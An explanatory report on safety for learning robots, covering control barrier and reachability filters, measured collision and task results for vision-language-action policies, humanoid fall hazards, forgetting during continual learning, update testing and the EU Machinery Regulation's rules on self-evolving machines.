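But a cart that brakes fully whenever a shelf is within 0.35 m can never park beside one. A monitor that used the cart's actual speed would let it move closer at low speed. A safety filter interferes even less, because it changes each command only as much as necessary.

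### How fast may the robot approach?

Many safety filters use a *control barrier function*. This is a formula, h, whose value is at least 0 when the robot is in a safe state and negative when it is not. If the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people, for example, h can be the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5 m. The filter allows only commands that meet this condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

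The value of h may fall no faster than α × h, where α is a constant the engineers choose. The maximum allowed speed toward the limit therefore falls as the robot gets closer, and is zero at the limit.

Suppose a person stands 1.5 m away and α is 1 per second. Then h is 1.0 m, so the robot may approach at 1.0 m/s at most. If the policy commands an approach speed of 0.8 m/s, the filter changes nothing. If it commands 1.4 m/s toward the person and 0.5 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 1.0 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. A robot that always approaches at the maximum allowed speed is 0.87 m from the person after one second and 0.55 m away after three, and it never comes within 0.5 m.

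If the person walks toward the robot at 1.6 m/s, h falls at that speed even when the robot stands still, which is faster than the condition allows. The robot has to retreat at 0.6 m/s at first, then speed up as the gap closes, approaching 1.6 m/s near the limit. An arm that could draw its gripper back by 0.8 m would run out of room in less than a second.

A higher α only delays the robot's retreat. With α = 3, the robot could still approach at 1.4 m/s when the person was 1.5 m away, but it would soon have to reverse, and near the limit it would have to back away at the same 1.6 m/s.

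Engineers also have to decide what the robot does when no command meets the safety condition. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose an emergency stop in *Your Model Already Knows*. Agarwal (2026) chose to carry out the policy's original command and record the event in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, which leaves the robot unfiltered when the filter can't find a safe command. Stopping is the better choice for an arm, because the arm is then still if a person walks into it.

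### Looking further ahead

Distance alone can be a poor measure of danger, because a fast robot may be unable to stop in the space it has left. Filters based on *reachability* instead calculate how close the robot will get to a harmful outcome if it acts as safely as it can from now on.

If the cart in the earlier example is 0.5 m from a shelf and moving at 1.0 m/s, it can stop with at most 0.25 m to spare. At 1.5 m/s, it would need 0.56 m to stop, so no command could prevent a collision. A reachability filter lets the learned policy control the robot until the robot is about to enter such a state, then switches to a backup policy designed to avoid harm. This is the simplex design with a calculated switching point.

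The calculation grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 possible positions and 100 possible speeds, the cart has 10,000 states. An arm with seven joints, each with 100 possible positions and 100 possible speeds, has 100¹⁴, or 10²⁸. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) note in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that the classical methods assume few variables and a known model of how the robot moves. For larger systems, researchers train neural networks to estimate the result. The estimate can be wrong, so a filter that relies on it lacks the certainty that was the reason for adding a programmed layer.

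### Results with obstacles that stay still

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built a control barrier filter around Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, which they did not retrain for safety. On a real arm, it works like this:

1. Laser scanners and depth cameras record which small cubes of space around the arm contain something.
2. A program solves Poisson's equation, which also describes the shape of a stretched sheet under pressure. The solution gives h a value of 0 on the surface of every obstacle and a positive value in the free space between them.
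3. The filter calculates h at hundreds of points on the surface of the arm and of any object it is holding.
4. It changes the joint speeds as little as it can while making sure that h falls slowly enough at every point.

They tested the method on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with obstacles near the target object or in the arm's path. Each version of the filter had 1,600 runs:

| What the filter protects | Runs without a collision | Tasks finished | Tasks finished without a collision |
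|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| The gripper only (an earlier filter, VLSA) | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| The whole arm, but not the object it holds | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| The whole arm and the object it holds | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

The complete filter reduced collisions far more than VLSA did, but it also left more tasks unfinished, so the two finished about the same number of tasks without a collision. In tasks that varied the target object, the complete filter lowered the success rate from 49.5% to 39.0%. The robot often kept reaching for something that the filter blocked it from touching.

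Even the best version collided in 8.8% of its runs. That is much better than colliding in three out of four, but nobody would accept either rate if the arm were hitting a person's hand instead of household objects such as milk cartons. The simulator also supplied noise-free information about the scene.

In a test on a real arm, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace while the robot moved a banana into a bowl. The robot finished the task twice, and h stayed positive throughout. This shows that the method can run fast enough on real equipment, but two successes are too few to show how often it fails.

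Wilkinson and colleagues had to make their map faster to process. A map with 1 cm cubes throughout a space 2.4 m on each side took 262 milliseconds, during which a person walks about 42 cm. They cut the time to 8.5 milliseconds by using 3 cm cubes for most of the space and 1 cm cubes only around the task.

### Results with obstacles that move

A filter is less useful if its information is old. To measure this, Park and colleagues added obstacles that moved into the robot's way during a task. One version of the filter got each obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the robot collided in about 71% of runs with this version, hardly better than the 76% with no filter. With a version that located the objects again at every step, the robot collided in about 27%.

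Agarwal tested a filter that guards the gripper, wrist and forearm. At the start of each run, a vision-language model identifies the hazard and a detector finds it in the camera images. A simpler program then tracks the hazard. The test covered six conditions, five with a moving hazard and one with a stationary hazard, with 624 simulated runs in each. With the filter, the share of runs with a collision fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, and the share of tasks finished without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%.

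These figures count any disturbance that shifted the hazard by more than a millimetre. The rate of recorded contact between robot and hazard fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. In tests with a small real arm, a person carried a bottle or box across its path, and the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

The simulated hazards moved at only 5 cm per second. A person walking at 1.6 m/s is 32 times as fast, so the filter would have far less time to respond and the arm would have to move much farther. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a fast obstacle has moved on by the time it appears in the robot's map, and that even with a perfect map, the arm may be too slow to avoid it.

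### What the filter has to recognise

The proof behind a barrier function applies to h, which is only as accurate as the information used to compute it. Wilkinson and colleagues say that a filter covering the whole arm should in principle allow no real collisions. They attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles the simulated sensors never observed, held objects that slipped in the gripper, and a flaw in how the simulator handles contact.

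Better perception would prevent only some of the filter's collisions. In the condition where Agarwal's hazard moved farthest away, the filter collided in 22.4% of runs. Given the hazard's exact shape and movement, which no real robot would have, it still collided in 18.4%. Some of the remaining collisions may occur because the filter does not guard the elbow or upper arm and only estimates how each part of the arm will move.

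A robot also has to touch some things to work, so the filter must distinguish the target from the obstacles, often using a learned network. On Wilkinson and colleagues' real arm, a trained detector draws boxes around the banana and the bowl, and the program treats the space inside those boxes as free. If someone's hand were inside a box, the filter could treat the hand as free space too. In six of Agarwal's 624 runs in one condition, the vision-language model named the wrong object and the filter protected that one instead.

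Park and colleagues identify the target from part of the learned policy's internal calculation, which shows which object the arm is heading for. Their filter treats everything else as an obstacle. This takes less than a millisecond and keeps the target up to date. But if the policy targets the wrong object, the filter stops protecting it. The simplex design avoids this weakness because its safety decision does not depend on anything the complex controller produces.

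How far engineers can trust a programmed layer therefore depends on the limit it enforces:

| Limit | What the layer has to know | A likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| No joint turns faster than a set speed | The speed of each joint | A faulty joint sensor |
| The robot stops if anything comes within 1 m | A distance reading | An object above or below the scanner's beam |
| The gripper avoids everything except the cup | Which object is the cup | A trained detector that confuses a hand with the cup |
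| The robot hurts nobody | Everything that could hurt this person | No formula covers it |

A speed limit does not depend on detecting anyone, so it still works when every camera misses a child crawling out from under a table. It makes contact less harmful but does not prevent it.

### Limits written in words

Many harms are hard to express as a distance. Tabbara and colleagues give the examples of spilling a liquid, making a stack unstable and putting something heavy on a fragile surface. A filter that measured only distance would have allowed the arm in the earlier test to drop a phone into water, since the arm hit nothing on the way. And a robot that helps someone into a coat has to touch them, so a minimum distance would prevent the task.

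Tabbara and colleagues tried to let people state a limit in words, such as "avoid the milk box". They trained one network to estimate whether an action would lead to a violation and another to suggest safer actions. In simulation, they used it to filter simple controllers that took no account of the stated limit. Each task had 50 test scenes:

| Task | Collisions without the filter | Collisions with it | Success without the filter | Success with it |
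|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block | 76% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
| Wipe up dirt | 84% | 72% | 62% | 6% |

Success in the second task, wiping, is the share of the dirt that the robot removed. The filter used camera images and prevented about one in seven collisions in this task, but it also prevented almost all of the cleaning. When the filter had the objects' exact positions instead, collisions fell to 48%, but the robot still removed only 9% of the dirt.

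The filter responded to the words. In the block-moving task, when one object was off limits and another was not, the arm touched the forbidden one in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%. With objects that were missing from the filter's training, the arm touched the forbidden one in 52% of runs, so the filter was itself vulnerable to the distribution shift it was supposed to guard against.

The training still relied on distances, because no available model could judge harm from a picture reliably enough. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on 250 images in which a robot had disturbed a forbidden object and 250 in which it had not. The model with the best overall score, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, identified only 56.4% of the violations. Another identified 85.6% but reported a violation in most of the images without one. Two models labelled every image safe.

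These were small simulated tests of an early method, so they do not show that limits stated in words can never work. But very little of such a filter is programmed, because trained networks interpret the limit and the picture and judge whether there is harm.

### When the filter spoils the task

A filter can also make the policy worse at its task. When the filter pushes the arm off its usual path, the arm ends up in situations that the demonstrations did not include, much as it does after one of the policy's own mistakes.

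Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this on a real arm. The robot had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle across the shortest path in every run. They trained π0.5 and a second model, GR00T N1.5, on three sets of 200 demonstrations. In one set, people worked in the usual way with nothing blocking them. The second also included curved or sideways routes, and the third included ways around an obstacle. The table shows how often the robot finished the task without a collision, out of 20 runs:

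| Training and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual demonstrations, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Usual demonstrations, filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied routes, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Routes around obstacles, filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Without a filter, the robot had a collision in every run, though it often still completed the task. With the filter, none of the 240 runs in the table had a collision, but π0.5 almost never completed the task. Varied demonstrations solved most of that problem, even when they included no obstacles to avoid. The number of demonstrations was the same in every case, so the improvement came from their variety.

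The varied training did not make the filter unnecessary. When Huang and colleagues switched the filter off, π0.5 with varied training avoided the obstacle in 80% of sponge runs, but in only 50% when the obstacle was unfamiliar.

By the standards of tests on real robots, 240 runs without a collision is strong evidence, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 80 runs. The tests also used a stationary object. A person who keeps moving would make the arm leave its path repeatedly, possibly during a movement that no demonstrator had to interrupt.

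Overrides affect safety as well as productivity. A filter that often leaves a robot stuck could bring more people within the robot's reach, as jams do. Owners may also be tempted to loosen or disable a filter that keeps the robot from finishing its work.

### When stopping is not safe

Every method so far needs a safe state for the robot to go to. A dynamically stable robot has to keep balancing even when it stands still, so its backup controller needs working motors, sensors, power and software. A safety function normally has to be able to work without these.

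Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that the company's third-generation robot, a Digit humanoid, had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell if it had trouble communicating with the controller.

The company later put the safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes this as keeping the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cutting the power. According to the same article, the safety controller's functions meet performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

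A controlled stop helps if the main software crashes or the robot loses its radio link. It cannot help if the battery fails or a knee motor breaks, because it depends on both. Agility Robotics acknowledges that these measures were not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, so it kept its robots behind barriers.

A fall could do a great deal of damage. The newest model, Digit 5, is about 1.8 m tall and weighs 128.8 kg, according to InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026). If its centre of mass dropped by 0.8 m, the fall would release about 1,000 joules. In the spring model that ISO used for contact with the chest, the 280 N limit for a brief impact corresponds to about 1.6 joules. The fall's total energy is more than 600 times that, though only part of it would go into the person underneath.

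The robot's height also matters. A 0.5 m minimum distance does not protect people from a robot that can fall on someone standing 1.5 m away. To protect people from falls, a barrier function would have to keep the robot at least 1.8 m from them, and farther if its arms are extended. Many shared workplaces do not have that much room.

### What the makers offer

For Digit 5, Agility defines working without barriers as sharing a space with people at a safe distance, not working in contact with them. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, the robot is meant to move aside or stand still when it detects someone at a distance. If the person comes very close, it can bend its legs and sit down. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, contrasts this with robots that shut off and need a restart.

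Sitting is a sensible way to reduce the danger of a fall, because a robot that is already low has less far to fall. But the robot has to detect an approaching person and finish sitting before they arrive, and someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in two seconds. Velagapudi would say only that the robot uses several kinds of vision-based sensors. Sitting also does not help if the fault that causes the fall comes without warning.

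So far, all of this is the company's own account of its product. Velagapudi said that Agility was still building the robot's safety file, the collected evidence that it is safe. TecnoAndroid gives the first half of 2027 for early access, while eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* had reported that the first units would reach customers in December 2026. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* announces that a Digit passed a safety inspection by a recognised laboratory, but the inspection covered an earlier model at one customer's site. The Bloomberg report on the launch, carried by Claims Journal, still rates legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than wheeled robots.

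Digit 5 uses a computer and software from NVIDIA to detect people. NVIDIA (2026) announced this system, Halos for Robotics, in June and calls it the first complete safety system of its kind. It includes a computer with built-in safety features, software for safety functions, and a laboratory that helps customers prepare for certification by outside bodies. It also uses cameras mounted around the workplace, which could detect people that the robot's own sensors cannot and so help with one of the failures in Wilkinson and colleagues' tests.

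In its technical introduction, NVIDIA calls safety driven by AI "the key". In the simplex design, by contrast, the safety layer is deliberately simple. If a trained network has to find the person before the robot can stop or sit, the network is part of the safety function. Agility Robotics accepts that developers have to measure how often such models fail and keep checking them once the robots are in use.

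NVIDIA's announcement does not include how often the system misses a person. NVIDIA cites more than 18,600 engineering years of work on safety for driverless vehicles, which measures effort rather than results. At the time, the software was available only in early access, and no outside body had yet certified Digit.

Amit Goel, an NVIDIA director, told the Wall Street Journal in a report carried by Mint that the part of the system responsible for safety and the part that does the work need to exchange information often. This could let a robot slow down or change course when a simpler layer would stop it. But the more the safety part relies on information from the working part, the more likely one mistake is to affect both.

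The German company Neura Robotics has a different plan for falls. Its founder, David Reger, says that if a joint stops responding, its 176-pound (80 kg) humanoid first tries to recover its balance, then collapses onto itself if it can't. This would make it less likely to hit someone 1.5 m away than if it toppled over. Mint reports Reger's description but no test results, and the robot may have difficulty folding up if the broken joint is the one that has to bend.

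Other companies avoid the problem by leaving out the legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts its robot's battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. The robot could still tip over on a ramp or while lifting something heavy at arm's length, although Dexmate's co-founder Yuzhe Qin says it will not fall. Without legs it can't climb stairs, but on a level floor it can brake, lock its arms and cut the power, so engineers can use the stopping distances and reliability calculations they already have.

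## Should a robot go on learning after it is put to work?

Robots can improve a lot by learning from their own work. In one 2026 experiment, a fleet of 96 robots raised its success rate at packing phones from 79% to 98%. But a manufacturer can also use such experience to train a new version and test it before putting it to work. Learning on the spot needs very little data and suits some delicate tasks, but someone may be standing next to a robot running an untested policy.

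### Three kinds of change

| Practice | What changes | When someone can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on the spot | The policy, while the robot works | Only after the robot has used it |
| Fleet update | A new frozen policy replaces the old one | Before any robot uses it |
| Storing facts | A map or a list of preferences, but not the policy | In advance, with a range of possible maps and preferences |

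Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a way for a robot to learn as it works. The large main model stays fixed and proposes a movement, which a small second network learns to adjust. A computer on the robot updates the small network hundreds of times a second, so each version lasts only a few milliseconds.

After training on only 15 minutes of its own data, the robot's median attempt at plugging in a network cable took 66 time steps, compared with 228 before the training and 146 when people steered it. The company suggests that robots could learn like this during normal use, but its results cover speed and success, not the safety of people nearby.

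A fleet can also receive updates too often for anyone to test each one. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 robots sent their recordings to a central computer, which sent back a new policy every 50 training steps. Although the robots did not train themselves, a bystander would still be near a robot running an untested policy, as with one that learns on the spot.

Storing facts is usually easier to control than changing a robot's learned settings. If a map wrongly shows a staircase as level floor, an engineer can find and correct the entry, and a programmed drop sensor can stop the robot whatever the map contains. The difference is less clear if a robot stores preferences as written notes and feeds them to a vision-language-action model. A note such as "always hand me things quickly" could affect many movements without changing any settings, so testers have to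 treat such notes like any other instruction.

### What robots gain from experience

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), a study of humanoids for shops, points out that a policy trained only on demonstrations cannot improve with use. Demonstrators cannot visit every kitchen, and a worn gripper may drop a cup that a new one would have held. The robot's failures at work show where the policy is weak.

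Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a method called RECAP that learns from both successes and failures. People mark whether each attempt succeeded, and a second network learns to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish. The training program then works out how many steps each stretch of movement saved, which it calls the advantage:

advantage = steps needed before − steps taken − steps needed afterwards

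If the robot needed 100 more steps to finish the task, and 20 steps later it needs only 60, the advantage is 100 − 20 − 60 = 20 steps. The program labels each movement positive if its advantage is above a threshold and negative otherwise, and trains the policy on both kinds. At work, the robot always runs the policy with the label set to positive.

When making espresso and folding varied laundry, Physical Intelligence's robots finished more than twice as many jobs per hour after this training and failed about half as often. In a stricter test, a robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which the earlier policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no new demonstrations or corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. The company did all of this training in batches, so it could have tested every version before using it.

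Wang and colleagues' fleet kept learning as it worked. In four hours, or about 60 hours of robot time, its average score on eight tasks reached 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning on older recordings had already brought the score to 0.88 before the fleet started work, so learning during the work added 0.07. It helped more on the four longest tasks, where it raised the score from 0.79 to 0.91.

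A person can also correct a robot while it learns from rewards. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the success rate eventually reached 100% in training, and by then people no longer had to step in.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), the 96-robot experiment, also tested how useful failures are. After initial training by people, the robots worked on their own and pooled their recordings. The training program took up to three seconds from just before each failure, searched for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot, and trained more often on what those robots had done, without copying the failed attempts. With 16 robots, this method raised the share of phones packed correctly from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the researchers switched off the search and trained on all successful attempts equally, the share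 fell from 79.2% to 64.2%.

Average success across five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. The researchers measured this on two robots that had contributed no data, which weakens the argument that each robot has to learn for itself. However, those two were the same model as the robots that supplied the data and did the same tasks, and homes differ much more than that.

The researchers also tried their own version of Physical Intelligence's on-the-spot method on a single robot. Judging by their figures, it averaged about 85%. The comparison is uneven because the fleets had 16 to 96 robots and the on-the-spot method is meant for short, precise movements. Still, the result gives little reason to think that a robot learns best alone.

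### Risky trials and bad lessons

A learning robot has to try movements whose results nobody knows. If it starts two movements a second and one in 100 is a trial, it makes 72 untested movements an hour. Physical Intelligence reduces the risk by training the small network to stay close to the main model's proposals, but a deviation of a few centimetres can matter when someone's hand is beside the gripper. Learning can also make a robot worse. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes robots whose policies, after too long without a success, quickly became so bad that recovery was almost impossible.

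The rewards in RECAP and in Wang and colleagues' work are for finishing the task, not for keeping people safe, and RECAP also favours finishing sooner. Suppose the arm in the earlier stopping example learns to move at 1.5 m/s instead of 1.0 m/s, with the same brakes. It would then have to stay 1.57 m from a person walking toward it, instead of 1.09 m. A programmed speed limit would prevent the arm from speeding up this way.

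Robots can also save time without moving faster. Wang and colleagues' robots finished sooner partly because they hesitated and retried less. But a reward for speed discourages pausing for someone's hand as well as hesitating needlessly. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety.

People can teach a robot bad habits too. Amin and colleagues' program labels every human correction as positive, which they consider reasonable if experts always give good corrections. But a hurried user might pull the arm across a child's path, and the program would treat that as an example to copy. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoids, instead assumes that human corrections vary in quality.

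Even corrections from skilled operators can make a policy worse. In the fleet experiment, training on corrections collected on a single robot sometimes lowered success on the three harder tasks. The researchers suggest that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. A household robot that learned only from its owner would have the same narrow experience.

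Giving a correction can also be dangerous. In *PAKT* (2026), a person holds down a button to pause the policy and can then guide the arm by hand. The method reduces sudden jumps when control switches, but *PAKT* does not claim to guarantee a limit on the force.

### How new learning erases old skills

*Catastrophic forgetting* is a severe loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. It happens because the same settings serve many tasks. For example, a policy might have only one setting, its grip force. Paper cups need 2 newtons and jars need 5. If the training program uses only recordings of jars, the loss doesn't penalize forgetting how to grip cups, so the program moves the setting to 5 and the robot crushes cups.

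A common remedy is *replay*, which mixes old recordings with the new ones. With equal numbers of cups and jars, a policy with only one force setting would end up at 3.5 newtons, which suits neither. A large network can learn a different force for each object, but only if its training still includes both.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on a real robot arm. They trained π0.5 on five tasks in turn, then tested it on all five. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include credit for partly finished tasks:

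| Task, in order of training | Trained on this task alone | After all five, no replay | After all five, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 97.5 | 0 | 95 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| 5 | 85 | 85 | 95 |

Without replay, the robot lost most of its earlier skills. Replay prevented this and also helped with later tasks. Keeping 2% of the recordings was enough to prevent forgetting on average, but with 0.2%, scores on earlier tasks fell by about 9 points.

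*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from simulation, where two large models trained with replay forgot almost nothing. Without replay, their success rates on earlier tasks fell by about 70 and 75 percentage points in one group of tasks. A little further training quickly restored lost skills, so the models had kept some of what they had learned.

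Replay can also hide a loss of skill in unfamiliar scenes. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, used replay while training an earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0, on four groups of simulated tasks. In familiar scenes, success on earlier tasks changed by less than 4 percentage points on average. When the researchers altered the scenes, for example by changing the lighting, the camera angle or the robot's starting position, success fell by 40, 48, 42 and 16 points in the four groups, often to nearly zero after one or two more tasks. The replayed recordings had shown only familiar scenes.

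These experiments measured skill at tasks, but a robot could lose a protective habit in the same way. If a policy has learned to wait while someone's hand is in the way, training it on new recordings without hands does nothing to preserve that habit. Manufacturers can replay recordings that include people, but Ruiz and colleagues' results suggest that those recordings need to cover many rooms and kinds of lighting. Amin and colleagues also limit gradual drift by starting each round of training from the original general model instead of the latest version.

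### Exploring behind a filter, or with nobody near

A safety filter can limit what a learning robot does while it explores, and some filters need no new analysis when the policy changes. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a robot arm with a filter had no collisions in 240 runs with six different policies. This is some evidence that one filter can work for several policies.

However, those policies did not change during the tests. A policy that keeps learning may learn movements that the filter should block but doesn't. For example, if the filter does not protect people from the arm's elbow, and swinging the elbow close to someone saves time, training will reinforce that movement. A filter also slows learning, because the robot gets no experience of the blocked movements.

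A robot could instead learn only when nobody is near. This prevents injuries during the trials, but current methods depend heavily on people. During the 96-robot run, operators watched for danger, marked the results and reset each robot's table every few minutes. The robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average. Physical Intelligence's 15 minutes of cable data took two hours to collect, mostly because of resets and other delays.

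Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that constant supervision limits how long and how widely robots can train, because people get tired, react late and cost money. Their method trains the robot without a person in the loop. In a home, though, a robot learning alone could spill water or knock over a lamp with nobody to notice. It would also get no practice around people, so someone would still have to test the new policy before the robot used it near them.

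### How much testing does an update need?

The evidence is clearest for testing each update before release, because some updates make robots worse. In the fleet experiment, training with only eight robots lowered success on two tasks. Amin and colleagues' robot assembled fewer boxes per hour after its first round of training, but after the second it assembled about twice as many as it had at the start.

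Delaying updates to test them does not necessarily waste much learning. The 16 robots packing phones ended with 75.0% success when they received a new policy every 100 training steps, 86.7% when they received one every 500 steps, and 80.0% when they received one every 1,500 steps. The difference between 86.7% and 80.0% could be due to chance.

The fleet researchers tested each policy in 120 trials per task. Each phone-packing trial lasted two to three minutes, so testing one policy on that task took four to six hours of robot time, plus resets. That many trials is enough to detect a large drop in success, but not to rule out rare harm. Even if none of the 120 trials had endangered anyone, the true rate of dangerous attempts could be as high as one in 40.

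To do less testing after an update, engineers would need to know how much the robot's behaviour had changed, which they cannot tell from the settings. They could run the old and new policies on the same recorded images and compare their commands. This takes little effort, but it covers only recorded situations, and a slightly different command can lead the robot into one that was not recorded. Repeating the old tests is not enough either, since Ruiz and colleagues' model would have passed them in familiar scenes.

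In the two simpler groups of tasks, the researchers found that a version that failed under one kind of change, such as different lighting, tended to fail under the others too. Testers might therefore detect a general loss by trying only a few kinds of change. In the harder groups, most scores fell to zero, so the researchers could not check whether the same pattern held.

For now, the amount of testing after an update has to depend on what protects people. If a laser scanner and a programmed circuit stop the arm, and the update cannot affect either, engineers have to repeat the tests of the task and confirm that the arm's speed, load and tools are still within the limits they used to calculate the stopping distance. If the learned policy has to recognise people or avoid handing someone a hot pan, they have to repeat the tests for each of those behaviours, because training could have weakened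 any of them.

To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one in 1,000 staged encounters, a manufacturer must run about 3,000 encounters without a failure. At one a minute, that takes 50 hours for each hazard, or 500 hours for ten. A manufacturer could do this twice a year, but not every 50 training steps. There is still no standard for how much testing is enough, because nobody has agreed on which hazards to include, how rare failures must be, or how small a change must be before engineers can skip some of the tests. Companies that adjust Physical Intelligence's models with their own recordings have the same problem, since each creates a version that no other company has tested.

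## What do law and standards require of a robot that learns?

From 20 January 2027, European law will allow a robot to keep learning after sale only if the changes cannot make it dangerous. An outside body will also have to assess any self-learning system that protects people. Experts disagree about whether this assessment rule covers systems that stop learning before sale, and the European Commission has not finished its guidance on the question. The Commission has until August 2028 to add detailed requirements for AI in machines. The first international standard for robots that can fall over should also appear in 2028.

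### Limits on what a robot may learn

The main rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It covers almost any machine with a drive system and at least one moving part, so it applies to most robots unless they fall under an exclusion. The word "robot" never appears in it, as the law professor Tobias Mahler points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024). Robots already on the market under the older Machinery Directive can stay on sale.

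Annex III of the regulation lists the safety requirements. Some of those for control systems apply only to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term that the regulation does not define:

| Requirement | Machines it applies to |
|---|---|
| No change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes in its "learning phase" | All |
| A log of safety software versions, available for five years after each upload | All |
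| No actions outside the machine's "defined task and movement space" | Self-evolving |
| Records of how safety software made its decisions, kept for one year | Self-evolving |
| A way to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe | Self-evolving |

The first requirement allows learning in service. An arm may learn a better grip, for example, as long as a programmed limit keeps it from learning to move faster than its stopping distance allows. The requirement is much harder to meet if the learned policy itself protects people. The manufacturer would have to show in advance that no later training could weaken that protection, and nobody yet knows how to do this.

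The limit to a defined task and space suits a factory arm better than a robot that follows spoken instructions. Mahler notes that customers usually decide what a robot does and where, and that they often change their minds. A manufacturer can define the space with a map, but an instruction such as "tidy up" hardly defines a task. Mahler expects technical standards to specify the details.

Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why. The subtasks that π0.5 generates as text could show operators what the robot will do. Explaining why is harder, because a network's explanation may not give the real cause of the robot's movement.

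In its risk assessment, the manufacturer must include hazards it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph) in the text the Council of the European Union published in 2023, the assessment should also cover planned software updates. An unplanned change that affects safety and requires new protective measures is legally a substantial modification, and whoever makes it must assess the machine again. A warehouse that retrained its robots on its own recordings to lift much heavier boxes could therefore take on the manufacturer's duties.

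### Who has to check the robot?

For most machines, the manufacturer does the assessment itself and then attaches the CE mark, which declares that the product meets European requirements. Annex I lists the exceptions, and those in Part A always need an assessment by a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to do this work. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), lists six categories in Part A. Two cover self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function, one for safety components sold separately and the other for systems built into a machine.

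Part B includes logic units that perform safety functions and devices that detect people. A manufacturer can assess these itself if it fully applies *harmonised standards* that cover all the relevant requirements, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Otherwise it has to use a notified body. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has officially cited, and a product that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

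EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a French article on the new rules, confirms that no harmonised standard under the regulation deals with AI yet. The Commission has been reviewing about 670 older standards and plans to add restrictions to those that do not cover new requirements such as AI safety.

### Does a frozen policy count as "self-evolving"?

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the regulation's requirement for outside assessment covers a frozen network, meaning one whose settings no longer change. Its reasons are that the network got its behaviour from learning and that its reactions to new situations are hard to predict even with fixed settings. Intertek has a commercial interest in this reading, since it sells services to companies that have to comply. But one of the regulation's recitals supports the reading, because it justifies outside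 assessment partly by these systems' dependence on data and their opacity, which frozen networks share.

The wording of the law better fits a narrower reading, in which not all training before sale counts as self-evolution. Annex I requires a system to have self-evolving behaviour and to use machine learning, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats these as two separate properties. If all training before sale counted, "self-evolving" would add almost nothing. Annex III also describes evolution as something that may happen during the machine's life, and Mahler takes "self-evolving" to mean self-learning.

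Another recital exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" that is "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". This leaves unclear whether the exemption covers a frozen network, which can no longer learn but whose behaviour nobody programmed in the ordinary sense.

The Commission's guide to the regulation may eventually favour one interpretation. By 11 November 2026 four chapters were out, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. One covers cybersecurity and parts of the rules for control systems, and the others cover seats, vibration and overhead power lines. The drafting group had not yet agreed on the text about AI in safety functions. The guide will not be binding. When the Commission's expert group discussed an unclear rule on seat belts in April, member states warned that courts would follow the law itself.

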